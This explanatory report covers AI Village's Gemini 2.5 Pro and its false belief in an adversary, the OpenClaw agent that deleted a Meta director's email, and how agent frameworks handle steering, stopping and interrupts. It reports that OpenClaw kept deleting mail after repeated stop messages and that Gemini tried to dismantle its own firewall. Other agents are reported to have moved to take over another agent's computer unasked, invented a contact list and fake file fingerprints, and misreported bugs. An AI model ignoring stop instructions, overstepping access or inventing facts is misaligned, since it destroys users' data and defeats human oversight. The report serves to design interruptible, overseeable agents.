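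Gemini was less stuck than it thought. The official results AI Digest announced gave it four orders, $106 in revenue and $22 in profit. The organisers suspected that Gemini hadn't checked its orders page lately. However, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by a Claude model, states that Gemini never listed a product.

### From bugs to an adversary

Over the following months, Gemini catalogued faults and gave them names such as "The Schrodinger's Repository". In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a week when it led the other agents in documenting 26 bugs. Many such bugs were probably the agents' own mistakes. According to AI Digest, during a debate contest in September 2025, the agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

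On 9 December, Binksmith told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this at once and recorded in its memory that the bugs it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". But later, in a chess tournament, it again wrote to the help desk about "game-breaking bugs", and quit when the staff suggested working around them.

By June 2026, Gemini was blaming an intelligent adversary, and it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with what it called irrefutable proof. In the week of 15 June, the goal for agents in its chat room was to beat as many games as they could. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) quotes Gemini's report of its "forty-second consecutive, documented replication of systemic attacks". By Friday, Gemini was on cycle 58 of the investigation and had finished no games.

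Much of this investigation concerned *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a text adventure from the 1980s. GPT-5.4 completed the same game that week with a perfect score of 400, so the game itself evidently worked, though Gemini's separate computer could still have had a fault. Gemini then tried to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, to publish the manifesto there. It took its trouble installing Hyphanet as evidence of a "Total System Lockdown".

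### Nine minutes on 22 June

On Monday 22 June, Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest moved all the agents into one chat room and asked them to help Gemini. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Tekofsky told Gemini it could let the others control its computer through a remote-access page. Tekofsky asked the others to remain "true to what you think is logical and real" while helping, so they were not told to play along with the adversary story.

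*Saving Gemini*, the AI Village organisers' account, describes what happened after fifteen models turned up to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro welcomed them, but it wanted help against the adversary. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that it might be wrong. A few seconds later, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved to take over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking. Meanwhile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was looking for a way to dismantle its own firewall, the software that filters network traffic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 strongly advised against that.

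Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited 30 seconds and told Gemini 2.5 Pro bluntly that the attack was imaginary. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided that they should calm the situation before any takeover. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead. Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were all ganging up on Gemini 2.5 Pro and proposed that they wait for it to answer.

Gemini replied that it would prove its case with Firestarter, a firewall tool abandoned in 2005. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but refused to touch the firewall, and added that Firestarter was the wrong tool. Opus 4.8 also asked Gemini not to use it. The others, particularly GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, had proposed simpler checks first, and Gemini concluded that going straight to Firestarter would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

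| Check | Result | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Contact an outside server with curl, a command-line program | It worked | Whether the computer could reach the internet |
| Simulate an installation with apt-get, a Linux software installer | No errors | Whether the installer could find everything it needed |
| Open Hyphanet's download page (GPT-5.4) | The page loaded | Whether the download site was available |
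| Identify the blocked connections (Opus 4.6) | Incoming traffic on ports 22, 21 and 113 | Whether the blocks were unusual |

The curl test was the most important. A simulated installation normally uses lists already stored on the computer, so it can succeed without a network connection. The three ports are for remote login, file transfer and an old identification service. Firewalls routinely block incoming connections to them without preventing the computer from downloading anything.

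Gemini wrote that the curl and apt-get results disproved its hypothesis, and it retracted the "hostile adversary" framework. Stronger evidence came soon after, when the Hyphanet installer downloaded at 8.33 megabytes a second.

AI Digest's summary puts Tekofsky's message at 16:00 and the agents' objections at 17:04, which seems to contradict the nine-minute figure. But the agents probably hadn't started work when the message arrived. Binksmith puts their start at 10 a.m. Pacific time, which is 17:00 UTC in summer, and an installer running by 17:21 is consistent with that.

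The other agents did use Gemini's computer, but apparently not to change its mind. GPT-5.4 watched the screen through the remote-access page and described what was happening, often more accurately than Gemini did. The shared typing that AI Digest describes came after the retraction, during the Hyphanet installation. Several agents typed into the same terminal at once and produced garbled commands such as "2kdir". Although fifteen agents could usefully comment on one problem, only one could usefully type at a time. GPT-5.2 apologised for its stray keystrokes, and Claude Opus 4.7 told everyone except one designated driver to stop typing.

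### How the notes made failures look like proof

Tekofsky traces the pattern to the merchandise contest. Gemini recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, so it expected the next missed click to be a system bug as well. It then recorded that "bug", which gave it more reason to expect another.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent's clicks fail 40% of the time because it aims badly, and sabotage would raise that to 80%. Each failure then doubles the odds of sabotage (0.8 / 0.4), and each success divides them by three (0.2 / 0.6). If the odds start at 1 to 100 and the agent makes 25 clicks, of which 10 fail, the result depends on what it writes down:

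failures only: 0.01 × 2^10 ≈ 10

failures and successes: 0.01 × 2^10 / 3^15 ≈ 0.0000007

The agent would be about 91% sure of sabotage if its notes held only the failures, but with the full record it could practically rule sabotage out. Notes that mention only failures give a language model the same one-sided evidence, although it doesn't calculate like this. If 58 rounds of investigation all start from the same wrong assumption, they don't count as 58 independent pieces of evidence.

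A good test can produce a result that would be unlikely if the agent's false belief were true. If a curl request would succeed only 5% of the time under a blockade and 95% of the time on an ordinary connection, one success divides the odds of a blockade by 19. That would lower the agent's confidence in the blockade from 91% to about 35%, and a second, independent success would lower it to 3%.

However, this works only if the agent accepts success as evidence against its belief. On the morning of the recovery, Gemini searched the web for firewall tools and got ordinary results. It concluded that its wording had got past the adversary's keyword filter. No test can help if the agent treats failures as proof of the blockade and successes as proof that it has outwitted the adversary. The curl check may have worked because the other agents had proposed it before anyone knew the result, which made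 the result harder to explain away.

### Did the correction last?

Gemini's memory contained the full correction at the end of the day and a week later. AI Village reports that Gemini accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them, because it still misclicked and now called everything a bug.

Two days after the recovery, Gemini spent nearly the whole day posting identical SOS messages about a text-encoding error. This time its computer seems to have been frozen, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), so it was reasonable to ask for help, though not to send the same message all day. GPT-5.2 passed the message to the staff, and one of them came to help. The following week, Gemini worked through about a dozen errors while trying to build the game NetHack from its source code. AI Digest describes GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 helping it with what look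 like ordinary programming problems.

Its profile page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, is less positive and says that the retraction "didn't hold for long". The page also describes newer cases. In November, Gemini misread a list and panicked, thinking all its code repositories had vanished. It also reported that a website's search was "completely broken", then admitted that its testing was flawed.

A Claude model wrote the profile, so the organisers' account deserves more weight for the first week, but it covers little beyond that. Both accounts could be right if Gemini stopped believing in an adversary but kept blaming its tools before checking them. In that case, the nine-minute intervention corrected one false belief, and the next one needed another correction.

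### Evidence or agreement?

Gemini may have changed its mind because fourteen other agents were telling it that it was wrong, rather than because of the tests. It tends to go along with others. Its profile shows that it agreed to 96% of 450 requests from other agents and followed through on 88%. Agreeing to do a task is different from giving up a belief, but a model this compliant might have retracted without any test. It did so in December, when Binksmith told the agents they were mistaken.

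The December retraction did not last, and new bug reports followed, while the June one was still in Gemini's notes a week later. This could mean that a correction lasts longer when the agent has seen the evidence itself, but there is only one case of each kind, and the software, the goals and the other agents had also changed in between. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", which show what can happen but not how often. The Village has only one Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one memory, and nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have developed the same belief. Controlled tests of corrections are better evidence of how models usually respond.

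AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* warns that the models that wrote the daily summaries could not see inside the agents' computer sessions, so they relied on the agents' own reports, which can be wrong. The error about Gemini's shop shows that a summary can get a central fact wrong. The accounts of 22 June also differ on Firestarter. In the organisers' version, Gemini was talked out of using it, but in the summary, Opus 4.6 explains a list of blocked connections that Firestarter was showing. Gemini may have opened the program without changing any settings. The full logs include screenshots that could settle this, and AI Digest shares the logs with researchers who apply for access.

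Gemini's published reasoning is doubtful evidence too. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a second, smaller model rewrites the reasoning, because the published tone often doesn't match that of the agent's messages.

The recovery also depended on a person. Gemini had been announcing attacks in a shared chat room for a week and was still doing so when Tekofsky asked the other agents to step in. Opus 4.8, one of the first two to question the belief, had been working in a different room that week. This may have helped, since Gemini's false reports can spread. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude models stop attempting tasks after Gemini models convinced them that the system was broken.

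### Smaller loops in the same record

In autumn 2025, AI Digest gave the agents a week to help one another with recurring problems. *Give each other therapy* describes how Gemini posted nearly the same message 11 times in 17 minutes, saying it was waiting for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 asked, "What simple, immediate action could you take instead of waiting?" Gemini replied that it had been stuck in a loop, and it stopped. Later that week it stayed silent for more than 175 minutes, which the summary calls productive, though silence alone doesn't show that Gemini was getting anything done. It also relapsed a few times, announcing that it was waiting silently.

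Grok 4, a model from xAI, pressed the Enter key more than 20 times without success. Opus 4.1 told it to stop and gave it the screen coordinates of a button to click instead. Grok 4 stopped about three minutes after the episode began, but it repeated the pattern dozens more times over the next few days. The agents agreed on a "2-action rule": an agent should change its approach after the same action fails twice with the same result. The rule is stricter than OpenDev's limit of three identical calls, but no software enforced the agents' rule.

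Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent more than 140 minutes trying to type into a shared Google document. It then tried a new document, where typing worked, which showed that the fault was in the first document and not in the keyboard or the whole system. It could have run this test in the first few minutes.

The most wasteful of these mistakes involved a list of 93 contacts for an event in June 2025. According to Tekofsky, the OpenAI model o3 made up the list, the other agents agreed it existed, and the search for it wasted more than eight hours. o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. No agent could correct the others, because they all had the same false entry in their memories. Several viewers told them the list had never existed. About ten days later, Binksmith was still explaining that one agent had probably invented the sign-ups and the rest had written them down.

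Such explanations don't always work. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist. When people told them it wasn't real, the agents took this for gaslighting. They treated the long search in their logs as evidence that the document existed.

Two days before the event, the agents believed nobody had signed up. Claude Opus 4 then opened the sign-up form itself and found eight real replies.

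## OpenClaw: from ignored stop messages to steering a running agent

Gemini read and answered the other agents' objections, but OpenClaw kept going despite four messages from its user. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched from her phone as the agent deleted her email. It was running on a Mac mini that she could reach only on foot. OpenClaw's developers have since changed how it handles messages that arrive during a run.

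### Four messages in three minutes

Goldman reports that Yue had used the agent on a small test inbox for weeks before she pointed it at her real one. She asked it what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw compacted the context and lost her instruction.

Willison also describes Yue's screenshot. The agent was running shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer, to search the mailbox and trash messages. One command included a note by the model about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent then ran more commands, including one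 with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Yue then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the machine.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the director lost hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered much of what was deleted.

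All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) raises the possibility that the story isn't real, partly because she never tried "stop" by itself. But OpenClaw's code from that month makes her account more believable, because it would not have treated any of her four messages as a command to stop.

Three separate things went wrong. The agent lost the instruction to wait for approval, Yue's messages did not change what it was doing, and she found no way to stop it from her phone.

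### The lost instruction

Yue's instruction to wait existed only in the chat, which compaction shortens. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, but the agent wrote her rule there only after it had deleted her emails, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) also stored instructions in files, but did so before leaving Codex to build a design tool for about 25 hours. The agent could reread the specification, plan and constraints at any time.

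Saving a rule in a file keeps it available to the model, but the model may not follow it, and other files may contain conflicting instructions. Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She wrote that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

A login that could read mail but not delete it would have been safer. If the agent forgot the rule, Gmail would reject the deletion, and at worst the agent would keep trying.

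### Why the messages may have changed nothing

Nobody has published Yue's settings or the agent's full log, so any explanation of why her messages failed is an inference.

OpenClaw may have delayed the stop messages. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a page from early January, the software by default held new messages until the current run ended, then gave them to the model together. The 16 January version of OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), from a project based on OpenClaw, describes the same default. If Yue had not changed this setting, the model would have received "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it had finished deleting.

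The agent may also have put a loop inside a single command. A script that finds 20 emails, deletes them and repeats until none are left is one tool call, even if it runs for ten minutes. The model receives no new text during that call, so a message can't redirect it. The note about looping fits this explanation. But the screenshot shows several commands, which means the agent was still starting new ones after Yue began to object, so one long command can explain only part of those three minutes.

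It is also possible that the model received her messages and carried on regardless.

### The words that would have stopped it

OpenClaw did have a remote stop. Before a message reached the model, ordinary code compared it with a short list of stop words and aborted the run if it matched. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the list before and after a change made in response to cases like this one. The old list had six entries, "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", as well as the command /stop. The whole message had to match, regardless of capitalization.

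| Yue's message | Under the old list | After the February update |
|---|---|---|
| A question about what the agent was doing | Ordinary message | Ordinary message |
| "Do not do that" | Ordinary message | Aborts the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | Ordinary message | Aborts the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Ordinary message | Aborts the run |

If Yue's copy used the old list, "STOP" would probably have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" could not have. According to PC Gamer, another user told her about the one-word command after she posted. An emergency stop that depends on exact wording is poorly designed, because people choose their words badly when they panic.

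Version 2026.2.24 added the new phrases. Its release notes also list stop words in other languages and support for punctuation, so "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" works (OpenClaw, 2026). The first draft of the change still treated "do not do that" as an ordinary message, but the release made it a stop phrase.

The code still recognizes a stop command only when it is the whole message. This prevents "stop adding my signature to drafts" from ending a useful run, but it also means that "stop deleting my email" goes to the model as an ordinary request. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* no longer lists "wait", perhaps because too many people typed it just before a correction, when they wanted to redirect the agent without ending the run.

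### Four ways to treat a new message

By late 2026, OpenClaw passed new messages into the current run by default. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four modes, which a user can set for each conversation.

| Mode | What happens during the run | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steer (default) | The model receives the message before its next decision | If the run can't accept the message, it waits for the run to end |
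| Followup | The message waits | Each message starts its own run |
| Collect | The message waits | Compatible messages start one run together |
| Interrupt | OpenClaw aborts the run | The newest message starts a new run |

For the failing upload to the document store, a correction such as "the field is called file" should go in steer mode because it can save the current run. A new request such as "Upload last month's report as well" can wait, and steering it in might only distract the model. The user can send just that message with the command /followup, without changing the mode.

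OpenClaw keeps up to 20 waiting messages per conversation by default. When more arrive, it shortens the oldest ones to a summary. If someone sent 25 increasingly urgent messages in followup mode, OpenClaw could condense the first and most detailed ones, much as compaction condensed Yue's instruction.

### Three deletions and one correction

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that the software waits for a tool boundary before passing a steering message to the model. A tool boundary is the moment after a tool call finishes and before the next call or model step begins.

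The model can request several tool calls in one response. Suppose a response contains calls to delete emails A, B and C, all from the user's sister, and each deletion takes ten seconds. Four seconds into the deletion of A, the user writes, "Keep everything from my sister."

If OpenClaw runs the calls in sequence, A finishes, since steering doesn't interrupt a call in progress. OpenClaw then finds the waiting message and skips B and C. If it runs the calls in parallel, all three have already started when the message arrives, so all three finish.

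The agent could also write one shell command that deletes the three emails in turn. OpenClaw treats this as a single call, so there is no boundary after A or B.

| How the agent deletes the emails | Wait before the model gets the message | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Three calls in sequence | 6 seconds | A |
| Three calls in parallel | 6 seconds | A, B and C |
| One shell command | 26 seconds | A, B and C |

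With three emails, the user loses two messages and twenty seconds to the shell command. Suppose there were 500 emails, deleted at one a second, and the user sent a correction after a minute. If each deletion were a separate call in sequence, the correction would save about 440 emails. If a single command deleted them all, the correction would save none, and the model would receive it more than seven minutes after it was sent.

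For each skipped call, OpenClaw adds a result to the context that reads "Skipped to process an incoming message." The model therefore has a record that B and C did not run. Without it, the context would contain three requests and one result, and the model might report that all three emails were gone. The record also lets the model request B or C again if the correction does not apply to them.

Even when calls run in sequence, OpenClaw starts the first one without checking for messages. If the user writes while the model is composing its request, the correction can save B and C but not A. OpenClaw does this to avoid discarding a new plan before any of it has run. That makes sense when the first call reads a file, but less sense when it deletes one. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) reduces this problem for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since a correction no longer has to wait for the model to finish its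 response on supported connections.

OpenClaw has changed the rule for skipping calls more than once. In January, a user who switched to steer mode could expect a message to cancel the calls that had not started. In the May version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, steering was the default, but the model received the message only after the whole batch had run. If the calls ran in sequence, the same correction would have saved B and C in January but not in May, and by November it would have saved them again.

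### Keeping the calls short

Under the current rule, once a user sends a correction, the agent can do no more damage than a single call allows, provided that calls run in sequence and the model obeys. For example, a developer could limit a deletion tool to 20 emails per call, so that a user who objects would lose at most 20 more.

This works only if the agent has no other way to delete mail. An agent with free access to the shell can bypass the tool by writing its own loop, and Yue's agent may have done so. Removing shell access would make the agent much less useful for other work, so a developer might instead block the mail program from running in the shell.

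Retries create the same problem. If the code around the upload tool makes four attempts with waits of 4, 8 and 16 seconds, the call lasts at least 28 seconds, and the model may not receive the correct field name until the call ends. If ordinary code retries all night with a capped delay, the person could send the answer at 10 PM and the model would not receive it before morning. These retries cost little, but they prevent the person from steering the agent while they run. A time limit on the tool ends the call sooner, so the model can receive the message.

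### Interrupting one tool

In OpenClaw's browser interface, a "Send now" link appears below a message that is waiting for a tool to finish. Clicking it interrupts the tool but not the run, so the model receives the correction sooner and keeps its earlier work.

In the example with one shell command, suppose the user clicks the link 14 seconds in, when A is already gone and B is being deleted. OpenClaw stops the command, waits for the process to shut down properly, and records that the user interrupted it. The model gets the correction at its next decision. C is safe, but the record doesn't show whether B was deleted, so the model should check the inbox before doing anything else.

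OpenClaw doesn't offer the link for tools that can't stop safely, such as commands on other machines and commands that the agent deliberately started in the background. Instead, it marks the message "Steering…" and shows an explanation of the wait.

The agent may start a long deletion in the background and then make a second call that only checks on it. "Send now" ends the check, but the deletion continues. The result includes instructions for stopping the background command, but the model has to follow them. A user who sees the agent respond to the correction could easily assume that the deletion has also stopped.

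### Asking it to stop and making it stop

OpenClaw passes a message like "Please stop deleting my email" to the model, which decides what to do about it. The /stop command instead goes to ordinary code that cancels the run, whatever the model would have chosen.

A typed request and the stop command also differ in what the user learns. OpenClaw warns that a typed request doesn't confirm that anything has stopped, and a message that appears in the chat may not have reached the model yet. Even the reply "I've stopped" is only text from the model, whereas the stop command reports what the software cancelled.

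That report is most useful when the agent has started sub-agents. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, /stop aborts the work in the conversation, clears the waiting messages and cancels any sub-agents, including those that other sub-agents started. It then reports how many stopped and how many failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. If five sub-agents are each clearing a folder and the reply lists four stopped and one failed, the user knows that one folder is still at risk.

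Openclaw Newsletter (2026) reports a June fix for a fault that kept /stop from working during a compaction the user had requested. Killing background processes still requires a separate command. The manual tells users to ask the agent to do this, which may not work if the agent is malfunctioning.

Killing everything on the host, as Yue did, may no longer stop an agent for good. When OpenClaw restarts, it now automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents from their saved history, including those cut off by a forced shutdown. This helps after a power cut, but a person who killed a runaway agent could restart the software and find a sub-agent deleting mail again. OpenClaw stops resuming a sub-agent that needs repeated recovery in a short time. An explicit stop remains in force after a restart, so it is worth using even when the processes are already dead.

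The chat service Slack leaves it to each agent's developer to make stopping work. Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* describes a message that Slack sends to the agent's software when a user presses the stop button. The software should end the work, clean up and confirm to the user that it has stopped. If the developer hasn't set up the software to receive this message, Slack shows a loading indicator that the user can't click, which is frustrating but better than a stop button that does nothing.

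### Who may steer a run

Yue was the only person messaging her agent, but many agents work in group chats. Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy a finance folder. Ana has permission to delete files there, but Ben can only read them. While the agent is working, Ben writes, "Clear out the March drafts too."

By default, OpenClaw passes Ben's message into Ana's run. The message keeps his name, but the run keeps Ana's permissions, so at Ben's suggestion the agent could delete files that he could not delete himself. The OpenClaw project discloses this openly. The default suits a small team whose members trust one another, because whoever spots a mistake first can correct it. In a large channel, anyone allowed to message the agent can influence how it uses the permissions of the person who started the run.

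An administrator can turn this off. Ben's message then waits and starts its own run under his permissions, and that run would presumably fail to delete anything. But OpenClaw doesn't tell Ben that his message is waiting. If he had written "Don't delete the March drafts", he might think he had prevented the deletion while the agent carried on. Yue may have made a similar mistake for a minute or two.

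Under a stricter setting, OpenClaw rejects the message and notifies Ben. For a warning, this is better than queuing the message silently, because he learns at once that he has to reach Ana. If the request is not urgent, he can resend it with /followup.

OpenClaw checks permission to cancel work separately from permission to steer it, so Ben may be able to redirect Ana's run without being allowed to stop it. That seems backwards in an emergency, because a bad correction can do more harm than an unnecessary stop, though a stop from the wrong person can also ruin hours of work.

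Scheduled jobs pose a different problem because nobody in the conversation started them. OpenClaw lets a signed-in owner with administrator rights steer such a job, even if steering between users is off. An owner on call could send the correct field name to an upload that got stuck overnight.

People also paste or forward other people's words into a chat. OpenClaw passes quoted text to the model as part of the conversation, but looks for commands only in what the sender typed. Replying "who wrote this?" to a message that contains only "stop" therefore shouldn't abort anything.

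### Steering in Codex and Replit

Codex has had a separate command for steering, turn/steer, since 6 February 2026, a little over two weeks before Yue's posts. Codex calls one request and the work that follows a "turn", and the command returns an error if no turn is active (Lin, 2026, *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*).

The error matters because an agent may finish its work before a user's correction arrives. Suppose the user writes, "Skip the second file," just as the agent finishes. Previously, as Lin's description of the change explains, the server could treat such a message as a new request while the user's program still treated it as a correction to the old one. The agent, with no work in progress, would then have to guess which file the user meant.

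A program can also attach the identifier of the turn to be corrected. Codex rejects the message if a different turn is running, so a correction meant for one job can't reach the next. The identifier was optional at first, but a copy of the manual hosted by Mintlify lists it as required.

Steering in Codex can't change the model, the working folder or the limits on what the agent may access. Those settings can only be changed when a new turn starts. When a program cancels a turn with turn/interrupt, Codex marks the turn as "interrupted" so the program can tell it apart from one that finished or failed.

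OpenClaw can also use Codex to do the work. In that case, OpenClaw gathers the user's messages for half a second by default and sends them as one correction. Codex decides when the model receives them, and OpenClaw's rule about skipping calls doesn't apply, so a user who switches to Codex can't rely on a message to have the same effect on calls B and C.

Replit, a service for building software in a web browser, lets users choose when the agent receives a follow-up message. In Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, "Steer" sends a message to the current turn and "Queue" saves it for the next. Steering is the default, and a keyboard shortcut switches to the other option for a single message. Users can edit, reorder or delete queued messages before the agent gets to them. Replit works through the queue only while the user has the project open, so jobs queued overnight may not run.

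| | OpenClaw | Codex | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the current run | Steer (default) | turn/steer | Steer (default) |
| Save a message for later | Followup or collect | Start a new turn afterwards | Queue |
| End the current run | /stop | turn/interrupt | Stop |

Replit also has a "Steer now" button, which moves a queued message into the current turn. OpenClaw's "Send now" link goes further and interrupts the tool that the message is waiting for.

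### Waiting for the boundary

Steering preserves work that an abort might waste. Choi writes that Codex had recently become easier to correct partway through a task without losing progress. Choi's own 25-hour Codex run used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. The run was uninterrupted, so it doesn't test that claim, but it suggests how much work a restart could lose.

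The price is delay, which is usually longer than the average tool call suggests. Suppose an agent makes nine calls of 2 seconds and one of 102 seconds, with no time between them. The average call lasts 12 seconds, so one might expect a message to wait about 6 seconds. But the long call takes up 85% of the time, and most messages will arrive during it. For a message sent at a random moment, the average wait is

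(9 × 2² + 102²) / (2 × 120) = 43.5 seconds.

Cutting the long call into ten equal parts would reduce the average wait to about 4.5 seconds, without making the work any faster. People are also more likely to object during a long call than a short one, because they have more time to notice that something is wrong.

A failed request to the model also delays any correction that is waiting. OpenClaw retries the user's original message first and handles the correction afterwards as a separate turn, so the correction arrives after the work it was meant to change. Someone worried about deletions is better off using the stop command than waiting for the correction.

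### Half-finished work and stray messages

Skipping calls can leave a job half done. For example, an agent might request calls to pay an invoice, record the payment in the ledger and email a receipt, in that order. If a message arrives during the payment, OpenClaw skips the other two calls. The model can use the skipped results to request those calls again, but if the user stops the run first, the invoice has been paid and the payment is missing from the ledger.

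A developer could combine steps that make sense only together, such as the payment and the ledger entry, in one tool so that no message can come between them. Steps that merely repeat, such as deletions, should be separate calls, because short calls limit the damage.

In steer mode, a message skips the waiting tool calls whether it is "thanks, looks good" or "you're deleting the wrong emails". The model then has to respond to the message and request the skipped calls again. This extra step costs about 50 cents with 100,000 tokens of context, at an illustrative $5 per million tokens and without caching. The model may also change a plan that was working.

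A sub-agent's report can also cause OpenClaw to skip tool calls. OpenClaw delivers the report at a tool boundary when the sub-agent finishes, sometimes without showing it in the chat, so a user may find skipped calls in the log even though nobody sent a message.

Stray messages could set off a loop detector. If an agent combined OpenClaw's skipping of tool calls with OpenDev's detector, which counts calls before they run, two badly timed messages could lead the model to request the same ledger entry three times. The detector would then block the third request, even though the entry had never been made.

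OpenClaw lets programs withdraw a user's message until its delivery begins, and the run continues as if nobody had sent it. Once delivery begins, the user can only fix a bad correction by sending another, which also has to wait for the next boundary.

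## LangGraph's interrupt: saving state and waiting for a person

A steering message helps when the person already has the answer and the agent is still working. If the person has to look something up, or is asleep, the run has to wait. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agent workflows, has a function called interrupt for this. It can pause a run for a minute or a month without keeping a program running.

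### From the question to the answer

A LangGraph workflow consists of nodes, each a piece of ordinary code that performs one step, such as calling the model or running a tool. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains how a node pauses the run. For the failing upload to the document store, it would work like this:

1. The node calls interrupt with a question, such as "The store rejects this upload. What should the field be called?"
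2. LangGraph stops the node and saves the run's state as a checkpoint. It files the checkpoint under a thread ID, a label for this run's history.
3. The program that started the run receives the question and passes it to a person, for example by email.
4. Hours or days later, the program starts the run again with the same thread ID and the person's answer.
5. The interrupt function returns the answer to the node, which sends the upload with the field name "file".

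The developer chooses where a run can pause and can attach conditions. For example, an agent might ask only about payments over $1,000, or only after a loop detector has found a repeated call. The person can edit the proposed action as well as approve or reject it. In LangChain's email example, they can change the recipient, subject or text before approving the message. Recent versions also let the developer specify the form of the answer. If someone types "thirty" where the code needs a number, LangGraph rejects the answer and the person can try again.

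According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph normally saves the state in a checkpoint after every super-step, the round of work it also counts toward its step limit. A workflow with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Developers can reduce storage work by having LangGraph write only when the run ends or pauses. Pausing is still safe in that mode, but if the program crashes five hours into a six-hour run, there is nothing to resume from.

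The interrupt function works only where the developer has put it, so it can't serve as an emergency stop. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, a developer wanted users to be able to stop an agent at any node and immediately send a new message. The developer found no built-in way to do this and wrote code that cancelled the run, but the saved conversation was then always missing some messages. One would expect this if the run was cancelled partway through a node, before LangGraph had saved that node's results.

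### What keeps running

Pausing one run doesn't affect the others. *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a forum discussion, explains that runs with different thread IDs keep separate checkpoints. If each of 50 agents has its own ID, one can wait all night for a person while the other 49 continue. Two simultaneous runs that share an ID can overwrite each other's saved state.

Branches within a single run are less independent. Suppose one branch uploads a report and another reconciles a ledger in six sequential nodes. At 10 PM, the upload branch pauses with a question about a field name while the ledger branch is in its first node. According to *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a pause never cancels a parallel branch, so that node finishes. But the second ledger node belongs to the next super-step, which can't begin until the upload node has also finished. The remaining five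 ledger nodes therefore can't run until someone answers the question in the morning.

A nested workflow avoids most of this delay. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* explains that a workflow inside another one counts its own super-steps, and the outer workflow treats it as one node. If the developer nests the six ledger nodes this way, all six can finish overnight.

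Because of the same rule, a safety check running alongside the agent can't stop the agent's current node by calling interrupt. The call pauses only the check, and the node runs to its end without waiting for a person to answer. The forum reply recommends that the check raise an ordinary error instead, which cancels the agent's branch.

Users sometimes want to keep talking to the agent while they wait for an approval. *How to handle async manager approval (HITL) while still allowing user interaction* describes an agent for an entertainment business that needs a manager's approval for large offers. If the developer pauses the conversation, the user can't ask about anything else until the manager replies. Running the approval separately, with its own thread ID, would solve this, but the developer then has to write code to bring the manager's decision back into the chat.

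### A payment sent twice

When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning, not from the line where it paused, because the checkpoint contains the run's data but not its exact position in the code. When the code reaches the interrupt function again, the function immediately returns the person's answer.

Suppose a node pays a $500 invoice, pauses for a person to answer "Should I email the receipt?" and then sends the email. When the person answers, the node starts again from the beginning and pays another $500. If the node paused three times after the payment, once for each of three questions, it would pay four times, for a total of $2,000.

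The simplest remedy, which LangChain recommends, is for a node to ask first and act afterwards. This is enough if the node pauses only once. If it pauses twice, anything it does between the first answer and the second question happens again after the second answer.

LangChain's own sample code for an email agent appears to have this problem. One node works through all the emails that the model requested in a reply, and it pauses for approval before each. If the model requests three emails at once, LangChain's rules imply the following:

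| The person approves | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | Sent | Waiting | Not reached |
| Email 2 | Sent again | Sent | Waiting |
| Email 3 | Sent again | Sent again | Sent |

The three approvals produce six emails. LangGraph remembers the earlier answers, so it doesn't ask the person again and nothing on the screen gives the repetition away. With n emails, the total is

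1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2,

so ten approvals would send 55 emails. The same formula applies to a node that keeps asking until it gets a valid answer. LangChain calls the repetition in that case exponential, but by its own description it is quadratic, which is bad enough.

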